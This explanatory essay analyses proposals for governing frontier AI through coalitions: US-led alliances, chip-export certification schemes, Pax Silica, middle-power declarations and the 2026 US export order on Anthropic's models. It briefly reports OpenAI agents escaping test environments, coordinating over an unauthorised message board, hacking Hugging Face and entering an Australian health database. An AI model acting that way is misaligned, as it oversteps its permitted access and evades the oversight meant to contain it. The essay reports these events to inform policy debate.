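# Governing frontier AI through small coalitions instead of universal agreement

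## Why some look to small coalitions for rules on frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of developing them. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is far from one now. Governments, researchers and some developers want international rules for these models, for example on how a company tests a model before release or what it must report when something goes wrong. The usual way to write such rules is to bring nearly every state into one negotiation. For frontier AI, such negotiations have so far produced a scientific panel, a recurring conference and several declarations, none of which obliges a developer to do anything. Some people therefore propose starting with a few states, firms or expert bodies that agree on rules among themselves without waiting for the rest.

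A group of that kind is a coalition, or club. Schengen began as one in 1985, when five European states agreed to remove checks at their shared borders without waiting for the other members of the European Community. An arrangement is minilateral if it is made by a few states chosen for their influence or shared aims. The G7, the seven rich democracies that met at Évian in June 2026, is minilateral, while the UN General Assembly, with its 193 members, is multilateral. The number of members matters most under a consensus rule, which lets any one member block a decision. NATO admits new members by consensus, so a single ally can keep an applicant out.

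Leaving states out of an agreement has drawbacks, and the standard examples come from climate policy. One is free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden, as a country does when it keeps burning coal while its neighbours pay to cut emissions. If the neighbours' steelmakers then move their furnaces to that country, the result is leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places where the rules do not apply. An AI developer would also cause leakage if it rented a data centre abroad to escape a training limit at home. A coalition can counter these problems by offering a club good, a benefit that members share and can deny to outsiders, such as time on a jointly owned computing cluster.

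### Why one country's rules are not enough

On 23 September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent, an AI model that acts on computers by itself, had got into a government database of health statistics. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) discusses this alongside a larger case from July, when a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated over an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Australia can punish an intrusion after it happens, but it has very little legal control over how a company in San Francisco builds and tests its agents.

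Misuse crosses borders just as easily. France has argued at the UN that AI gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses. A pathogen designed with a model's help would not stay in the country that licensed the model. In September, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, warned the Security Council about misuse on a catastrophic scale, the concentration of power in a few hands, and AI that escapes human control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him describing the danger as one that "none can contain alone".

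When power over AI is concentrated in a few countries, others become dependent on them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford paper that Bengio co-wrote, describes two bad options for states without frontier models. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, they expose themselves to data theft, service restrictions and the selective withholding of the best capabilities. If they hold back, they may fall behind in productivity, science and military strength.

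Many AI harms can be handled without international agreement, at least for a while. Sexual deepfakes, for example, took up part of the opening session at the UN's Geneva conference in July 2026, but a country can ban them on its own and prosecute the people who make them within its borders. It can't readily do the same with a training run on another continent.

### Who builds frontier AI, and where

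Compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models, is the easiest part of the industry to count. In November 2025 Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, the research group Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the same American and Chinese shares, but its dataset covers only about 10–20% of world capacity. If Abecassis and colleagues took their figures from that dataset, which seems likely, their estimates rest on a rather small sample.

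A newer estimate based on customs records, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (updated in October 2026), is that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. A Taiwanese news report on that release, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, puts the American share of newly acquired compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%. It also reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but relies on less powerful ones, which partly explains its low share of compute. The older estimates therefore probably had the American share about right and China's too high, and the newest figures show the American lead growing.

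Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's cumulative AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Cost keeps newcomers out. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, expects the biggest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters this year, about 2% of US GDP. Further up the supply chain, a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

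Frontier AI developers are concentrated in the countries with the most compute, the United States and China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX are American, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are Chinese. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain, but its parent company is in California. France has Mistral, probably the best-known developer outside those two countries. A chart by the commentator Dror Poleg, drawn from Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

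Capability depends on more than compute, so these shares call for some caution. Stanford HAI points to OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that gets results comparable to those of SpaceX's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), thanks to careful selection and cleaning of its training data. Developing frontier models still takes large-scale compute, but if such efficiency gains continue, many more developers will later have the abilities that only a handful of firms have today. A rule that covers only those firms will then apply to a shrinking share of the developers with those abilities.

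A deal between the United States and China alone would cover nearly all frontier training, while a treaty among 190 other states would cover almost none. Which states sign therefore matters much more than how many do. This is the best argument for small coalitions, but it is also a serious problem for any coalition that doesn't include both countries.

### What the UN, the G20 and the summits can bind

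Governments are interested in AI, but the existing international bodies have limited power to govern it. The Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who wrote their first report in three months. The panel can establish facts and issue warnings, as it did again in September with an account of the July break-in, but it has no authority over any state or company. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, is open to all 193 UN members and to companies, academics and civil society. About 1,500 delegates came, according to 每日经济新闻's *首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行* (2026),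 to discuss four priorities: the opportunities and effects of AI, gaps in countries' capacity, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights with human oversight. The Dialogue writes no rules. Its mandate is to provide a platform for discussion, according to 王 and 陈's *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (2026). The next session is in New York in May 2027.

It does give a hearing to countries that would have no seat in a small club and would receive its rules already written. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, told the Geneva meeting that AI is too consequential for a few to shape, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Song Haitao, a member of the panel who heads a research institute in Shanghai, said that many developing countries lack the means to assess models, audit their safety or take part in setting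 standards.

The UN Charter requires every member state to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so the Council could in principle bind the whole world. But any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto a resolution. On 23 September 2026, France used its turn in the presidency to convene the first Council meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. The meeting was a briefing, so it created no obligations.

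When the UN Security Council discussed AI, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for more international cooperation, according to Xinhua. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and fast reporting of incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that would let states evaluate frontier models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls, with any talks held between governments and by consensus (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Both the United States and Russia hold vetoes, so a binding resolution looks out of reach for now.

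Outside the UN, the texts are even weaker. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and its technology ministers issued a statement in September 2026. But the group has no founding treaty and no means of enforcement, so a ministers' statement expresses intentions that each government is free to ignore. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, even though it was not legally binding. JD Vance, the American vice president, had warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government, by contrast, complained that the text was unclear on global governance and did not address national security in enough depth.

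*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 paper from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis, once the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. Chatham House's analysts see little reason for Washington to accept limits by treaty when it can regulate its own companies. Beijing, they think, cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also warn that the need for consensus at the UN weakens texts to what every country will accept. Events since March fit the argument about a crisis only in part. The July break-in was at least a small crisis, and by October the United States and China had a narrow deal on AI incidents, but the American position on global governance had not softened.

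### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The clearest example of a consensus rule in AI negotiations comes from arms control. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties, restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its members have talked for 13 years about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. When they met in Geneva in November 2026, more than 100 states wanted a new law. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) pushed for negotiators to finish a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting.

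The UN talks on AI killer robots required every party to agree, and Russia did not. An all-night session ended on 21 November with a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also names Russia as the state that blocked formal treaty negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames big arms producers more broadly, including the United States.

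After 13 years, governments will draft a text, which can be seen as progress, and they have until 2028 to do it. But they will draft it under the same consensus rule, so a state that refused a treaty mandate in 2026 can refuse a binding text two years later. By the Guardian's count, the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years; a 2003 protocol deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war. AI is also advancing faster than the negotiations. Thirteen years before the Geneva vote, software that could label photographs counted as impressive AI.

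When talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to produce a ban on anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, Canada led a group of willing governments in negotiating a separate treaty, which they finished in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Russia has since mined large parts of Ukraine. Defenders of consensus can fairly argue that this is what happens when a treaty leaves out the states with the most weapons, while their opponents can respond that well over a hundred countries gave up mines without waiting for Russia to agree. Frontier AI is a harder case because so few countries build it that, if one or two refused to join, most development could fall outside the rules.

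### Four answers, and where they part

People who don't want to wait for universal agreement disagree about who should set the rules first. Some favor a coalition led by the United States and its allies, arguing that these countries have most of the compute and the leading firms and can offer access to both in return for compliance. Others favor the middle powers, states other than the United States and China that have substantial economic or technical strength. Supporters think these states could pool their computing power, researchers and markets to avoid depending on the United States or China. A third group wants firms and expert bodies to write the rules, arguing that they understand the systems best and can revise standards faster than diplomats can.

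The remaining camp mostly or entirely rejects the idea of governing frontier AI through small coalitions. Its members argue that rules that exclude China would just move the race elsewhere, and that the world has no duty to obey rules made without most of its countries. Some want a direct bargain between the United States and China. Others prefer the UN, or the World AI Cooperation Organization that China promotes.

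Much of the disagreement is over factual questions about how small coalitions behave. One is how small a coalition can be before free-riding and leakage cancel out what its members gain by acting. Another is whether the few suppliers of chips and models can withhold them from outsiders, and for how long, before the outsiders find another source or build their own. Much also depends on whether states and firms that had no part in writing the rules follow them anyway, because a coalition that governs only its own members will do little about a model trained elsewhere.

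## The case for a coalition led by the United States and its allies

The United States and its allies control most of what a developer needs to build a frontier model. They contribute more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain (O'Keefe, 2024, *Chips for Peace*). Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips. Many steps in this chain have only one to three suppliers (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). By comparison, each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that coordinates nuclear exports, has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

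Supporters of a US-led coalition argue that a handful of governments with similar worries could agree on safety standards much faster than the UN can. Under their plan, only states that adopted the standards could buy advanced chips and use the best models. Staying out would become more expensive as each new member added its market to the coalition. Companies would also have few places to escape the rules, because a country that can't get the chips can't host a frontier training run.

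### Amodei's essay

Amodei makes the most prominent recent version of the argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published in June 2026, shortly before the G7 met at Évian. If AI keeps improving with more compute for another year or two, he expects systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", able to work on weapons, intelligence and science at once. A nation whose AI was three years behind such a system might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make autocratic repression permanent. He therefore wants democracies to stay ahead and to agree on safety rules while they do.

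Amodei bases those rules on aviation regulation. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Developers would have to protect their model weights and promptly report serious incidents. Coalition members would adopt compatible versions of these rules, so that companies would not have to pass a different test for each country's regulator.

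Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would also defend one another against AI attacks, speed up approval of AI-designed drugs and coordinate their response to job losses. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and gradually admit others willing to meet its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, but thinks even a partial coalition would put democracies in the best position to contain the countries that stay out.

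The proposed coalition would be both a safety club and a strategic alliance, and the two purposes can conflict. Including Chinese developers in the testing system would be useful for safety, but the strategy aims to leave them short of chips. Since members would also have to reject AI-powered repression, Beijing could accept every safety test and still not qualify. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so its chief executive has a commercial interest in cutting off their chips, although his proposal would also let a government keep Anthropic's own models off the market.

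### Three proposals over lunch at Évian

On 17 June 2026 about a dozen technology executives joined the G7 leaders for a closed-door lunch. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* cites people with knowledge of the discussion who spoke to CNBC. They said Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on structured access to frontier models, which means controlling who can use them and on what terms. He also wanted a trade in chips and critical components that excludes China, and joint work on AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence.

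Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called for a narrower arrangement, "a U.S.-led standards body" working closely with "the international democratic community", as quoted in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Such a body could, for example, write a common test for dangerous biological knowledge without controlling chip sales.

Sam Altman proposed an international forum that, according to an OpenAI briefing, would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and give governments a place to cooperate. That description does not exclude any country, including China. But Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters after the lunch that the forum would be for "the different democratic countries" and that the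 United States would lead it. Lehane added that the standards could be a path to continued access to frontier models, which is close to Amodei's idea of a club that rewards its members with access.

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead a coalition, according to two of the people who spoke to CNBC. The leaders made no commitments. In a commentary two weeks later, Brookings advised the G7 to accept the companies' offer of common standards, provided that governments and civil society help write them and compliance is compulsory. If compliance were voluntary, a developer could ignore any standard it disliked.

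### What the G7 did next

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a more specific idea with his G7 counterparts on 22 September, a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Carney had suggested a body like the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries and central banks monitor risks to the global financial system.

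France chaired an online meeting of the G7's digital ministers on 20 October. The chair's statement called for a coordinated approach to identifying risks from frontier models and sharing information about incidents, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), which draws on the Japanese government's provisional translation. The ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before release. They preferred to build on existing work, such as the international network for AI measurement and evaluation, the technical standards bodies and the voluntary Hiroshima reporting framework.

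The G7 also considered a dedicated high-level group, which the chair's statement lists only as an option. The G7 already handles AI through four separate channels (one for digital policy, one for national cybersecurity agencies, one for financial supervisors and one under the foreign ministries). The new group would connect them, for example if a serious and fast-moving development affected all four. Even if the G7 sets it up, coordinating officials is a much smaller job than the pre-release model evaluation Canada had in mind.

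This is weak support for the claim that a small group can act quickly. A smaller group has fewer members who can veto a decision, but those members may still lack the will to act. The G7 has no Chinese or Russian member to block it, and its leaders heard the case directly from the people who build the models, yet four months later its ministers were still discussing who should coordinate with whom.

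### How access would depend on rules

The Évian proposals did not specify how a government would earn access. Three older designs are more specific. The first comes from *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions and leave individual firms to national regulators.

1. A group of aligned states agrees on minimum standards and sets up the organisation.
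2. Each state that wants a certificate passes laws requiring three kinds of licence: for training and releasing large models, for the firms that train them, and for large data centres. A licensed data centre may not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer.
3. The organisation checks that the laws meet the standards and that the state can enforce them.
4. Certified states refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and refuse to export chips and other sensitive inputs to them.

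As an example, Trager and colleagues suggest licensing any model trained with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training) and any data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips. They expected the training threshold to need adjusting, and it does. Belfield puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the threshold.

In a stricter version, a state can't get a certificate unless it writes the trade restrictions into its own law. This addresses a common weakness of treaties, that every member wants someone else to bear the cost of punishing a cheat. If the restrictions are already law, punishment follows by default, and governments have to make a political effort to stop it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that such an agreement is harder to launch, and that the departure of one large market could set off a cascade that weakens or ends it.

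The import ban looks like the weaker half of this design, because a customs officer can count chips in a crate but can't easily tell which country's AI model wrote the software in a car. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export-control law would have to adapt.

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement relies only on controlling chips. It borrows from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which bars members from exporting nuclear material to states that lack international safeguards. An International AI Agency would set the safeguards, and members would not sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that had not met them. Five suppliers would have to take part: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The rule would not affect ordinary electronics, since advanced AI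 chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips.

Suppose Saudi Arabia wanted to build a data centre large enough to train a frontier model. It would first have to require risk assessments and independent tests of such models at home, and let the agency monitor compliance. If the agency found the Saudi system adequate, the suppliers could sell the country the chips. If Saudi Arabia later stopped enforcing the rules, the suppliers would withhold the next generation of chips. Belfield argues that the country would soon feel the loss, because chips improve so fast that a stockpile quickly goes out of date.

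Belfield would build up to this in stages. Six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, could begin by recording the owner of each advanced chip in a shared registry. Suppliers would then document every transfer, and auditors would make random checks. Later chips would carry security features. One would time a chip's response to a signal to check whether the chip is much farther away than its owner claims. Another would slow or stop a chip unless it regularly received a signed approval. Members would not use chip sales to enforce the agency's safeguards until the last stage.

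The plan has drawbacks, several of which Belfield concedes. It rewards smuggling, and it gives excluded states a reason to make their own chips or find ways to train models with fewer chips. States with no frontier rules of their own may resent it, as many resent the division between nuclear and non-nuclear powers.

O'Keefe tries to reduce that resentment by offering states benefits for joining. Members of "Chips for Peace" would make three commitments: to regulate frontier AI at home, to share its benefits, and to stop non-members from undercutting the other two. Poorer members would help decide what form the benefits took, such as subsidised use of models, dedicated computing capacity or cash. A central organisation would write the standards, and each member would put them into its own law. Inspectors and other members would check compliance, and a state that persistently broke the rules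 could be expelled and lose its supply of chips and models.

Sharing computing power and model weights is risky because a country could join, collect both, and then leave. Suppliers can also break the agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes shared chip export controls among its options, but describes them as hard to protect against a member that later decides to break the agreement. Chips that need regular approval to keep working could help with a country that leaves, if they prove hard to tamper with, but they would not stop a supplier from selling chips without that requirement.

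All three designs also take time. Trager and colleagues thought governments could agree on the structure of a regime within six months of a summit and leave the standards for later. If the G7 had begun that process at Évian, the six months would end in mid-December 2026.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the minerals, chips, energy and data centres on which AI depends, is the closest existing thing to a US-led AI coalition. Seven countries signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. They include the EU, on whose behalf the European Commission signed on 25 June 2026. The Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)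 presents the step as a way to strengthen supply chains and create opportunities for European business.

The declaration binds its members to very little and sets no deadlines, inspections or penalties. In the text attached to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), the signatories mainly state shared views and offer encouragement. Their most concrete promise is that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. They also intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against unfair trade practices, and see the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technology.

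The *Pax Silica Declaration* contains no safety rule for AI models. The signatories call trustworthy systems essential to their security but don't say what makes a system trustworthy, and they say nothing about testing models, reporting incidents or delaying releases.

At a second summit in June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which commits them to favour growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs the initiative, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", in a speech reported in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. The dangers he mentioned were threats to critical infrastructure and cybersecurity. Signatories could still regulate frontier models, though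 they have now endorsed a statement that gives priority to growth.

In November 2026 a smaller group went a bit further. Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared task (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML respectively, did not sign.

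Both do belong to the wider group. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan as participants, and The National lists the Netherlands as a member. Pax Silica therefore already includes all five suppliers that Belfield's agreement would need, but its members have no agreement to withhold chips from a state that fails to regulate its developers. Bean acknowledges criticism that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and odd in its membership, since it leaves out Canada and Mexico, but still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. Coalitions can start loosely and add duties later, and the working groups may be a beginning. For now, Pax Silica is good evidence that Washington can bring allies together on AI supply, but it provides no evidence about safety.

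### Who counts as a democracy

Amodei and Hassabis both want a coalition of democracies, but there is no agreed list of them, and governments that want chips, energy and investment have reasons to be flexible about who joins. The UAE and Qatar, both monarchies, became the eighth and ninth signatories of Pax Silica, according to the Hudson Institute. Kazakhstan has joined too. Canada is a democracy, and its prime minister agreed at Évian that the United States could lead, but it had not joined when Bean wrote.

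One reply is that democracies are only the starting point. In Amodei's version, other countries can join once they meet the standards. The difficulty remains, because somebody must decide whether a monarchy's use of AI for policing counts as repression, and members that depend on that monarchy's money or energy may not judge it fairly.

Certification offers a clearer boundary. Under Trager and colleagues' rules, a state qualifies if it licenses and monitors its developers, whatever its form of government, so the UAE could qualify while a democracy that did not regulate its AI companies would not. This test is fairer and easier to check, but it raises the awkward question of whether to admit China. Belfield expects China to be outside at first and presents the agreement as a way for it to regain access to advanced chips, which existing controls deny it whatever safety rules it adopts. Amodei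 wants to deny chips to adversaries, and O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should be members.

Supporters of the coalition need to decide whether China can earn access to chips by regulating its AI developers before they can know what the coalition will achieve. If China can, the members may have to sell their main rival the means to catch up. If it can't, the offer of chips gives Beijing no reason to adopt the coalition's safety rules, and the coalition can influence Chinese AI only by slowing it down.

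Ryan (2026), responding to Amodei in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects to any closed group, however well defined. He argues that the dangers would cross the coalition's borders while its inspectors could see only what happened on members' territory, and that countries that had no part in writing the rules would have less reason to cooperate. Trager and colleagues also want a broad regime eventually, but argue that a small group may be necessary for any early agreement, and that it could make a wider agreement easier to reach by giving members a fallback if the larger talks fail. Starting with a small group seems right, provided it does admit other countries later.

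### Whether allies can rely on Washington

A coalition built on access to American technology also depends on American policy, which has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set a framework for chip exports and, for the first time, put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. The Trump administration rescinded it that May. The Carnegie Endowment calls Pax Silica a reversal because it promises partners the full range of American AI and has so far attached no licensing requirements. In June 2026, five days before the lunch at Évian, the Trump administration imposed controls on Anthropic's newest models, and the company switched them off worldwide in response.

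Some of these policy changes reflect a dilemma. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment warned that tight controls would shut American companies out of large markets, while loose ones would let large-scale chip smuggling continue. It recommended sorting countries into tiers, with better terms for partners such as India, Israel and Poland. But an ally deciding whether to rely on American models in its hospitals and ministries may worry more about another policy change than about the reasons for the earlier ones.

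Asked about the Anthropic controls, a State Department representative told The National that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", and that Pax Silica rests on that understanding. The law also provides some continuity, since the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 remained in force after the government dropped the Diffusion Rule (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). But a lasting power to restrict exports does little to reassure allies, because it also lets the next administration change the terms.

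The designs offer a better answer by limiting Washington's discretion. O'Keefe wants procedures that "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", and the stricter version of certification would put the trade rules into each member's law, where an official could not change them by letter. An American government would have to agree to those limits. If it later withdrew, the coalition would lose its largest market and many of its chips. Trager and colleagues fear that this kind of departure could bring down the arrangement.

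To lead the club, the United States would also have to meet its standard. The executive order that Trump signed shortly before the leaders met at Évian provides for voluntary safety tests, according to Axios, while a certificate from the proposed International AI Organization would require compulsory licences. The United States would not qualify if it regulated its frontier developers on the terms of that order.

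## The case for a coalition of middle powers

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public model, with hundreds of millions of users, and Mythos 5 was the more capable cybersecurity system underneath it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To ensure compliance, the company switched off both models for all its customers.

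The government's letter did not explain its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. The company objected that the jailbreak had uncovered only a few minor software flaws, all of which were already known and could be found by other public models. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's response to problems with the release.

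Americans got one of the models back first. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected users, whom GovConWire describes as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the US government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

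The order probably did little practical damage to allies. They lost two models for less than three weeks, while Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models remained available. But the order alarmed them because it made no exception for allies. Andrea Renda, a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies, said the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset", and that Washington had begun to use AI as a weapon against its traditional allies (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Making China the elephant in the room’*). Manthorpe describes a "major panic" among people outside the United States who think about AI, many of whom urged their governments to act, in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*.

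### What middle powers can bargain with

States with few or no frontier developers still have things that developers and great powers want. They buy AI, supply parts of the chip industry (the Netherlands controls the most advanced lithography machines), run research institutes and vote in international bodies. Supporters of a middle-power coalition argue that these states can act together to demand safety terms that neither the United States nor China will propose. The American government prefers voluntary testing, and the deal it reached with China in the autumn covers little beyond incidents between the two countries. In *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own*, Phar and Li (2026) argue that a hotline may help the superpowers manage their crises but will not protect Southeast Asia from the collateral damage.

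Buying power is the easiest of these assets to use. Suppose Japan, Canada and Germany agreed that their public services would buy only models that an independent institute had tested. A developer would almost certainly accept a few weeks of testing rather than lose three large customers. If the same governments demanded a year's pause in training, the developer might well give up the customers. Middle powers are therefore much more likely to win small concessions, such as independent tests and incident reports, than a slower pace of development.

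The June order exposed two problems with this plan. Refusing to buy a model hurts the buyer too, and allies had just gone without one and disliked it. The US government can also stop a company from accepting foreign terms. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had helped Anthropic probe Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. An order against access by any foreign national would, on its face, shut out British testers. Independent testing of American models by a middle power therefore depends on American permission.

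As Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall said in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* that Britain would keep using the best foreign technology but wanted to depend on it less, to gain leverage over the issues that matter most to it. IGCC's *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* makes the bolder claim that for at least eighteen months the most consequential decisions on AI governance will come from Seoul and Tokyo. That seems overstated because neither government can stop a training run in Texas, though both can decide what companies may sell to their citizens.

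### The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration

On 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council's meeting on AI, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories represent 20 states and the European Commission, because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. The states include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the UAE. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

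The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and access for independent evaluators. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has the expertise to evaluate AI models. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

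This programme is more ambitious than anything the G7 has agreed, and it comes from a more varied group of countries. But no signatory promises to do anything by a particular date. The signatories call for "mandatory" testing in a passage addressed to companies, although only governments can make testing mandatory, and each signatory could have announced its own testing law.

Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) on 9 November. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. All 18 commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing their non-sensitive test results in a standard format,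 and to systems for reporting incidents and giving early warning.

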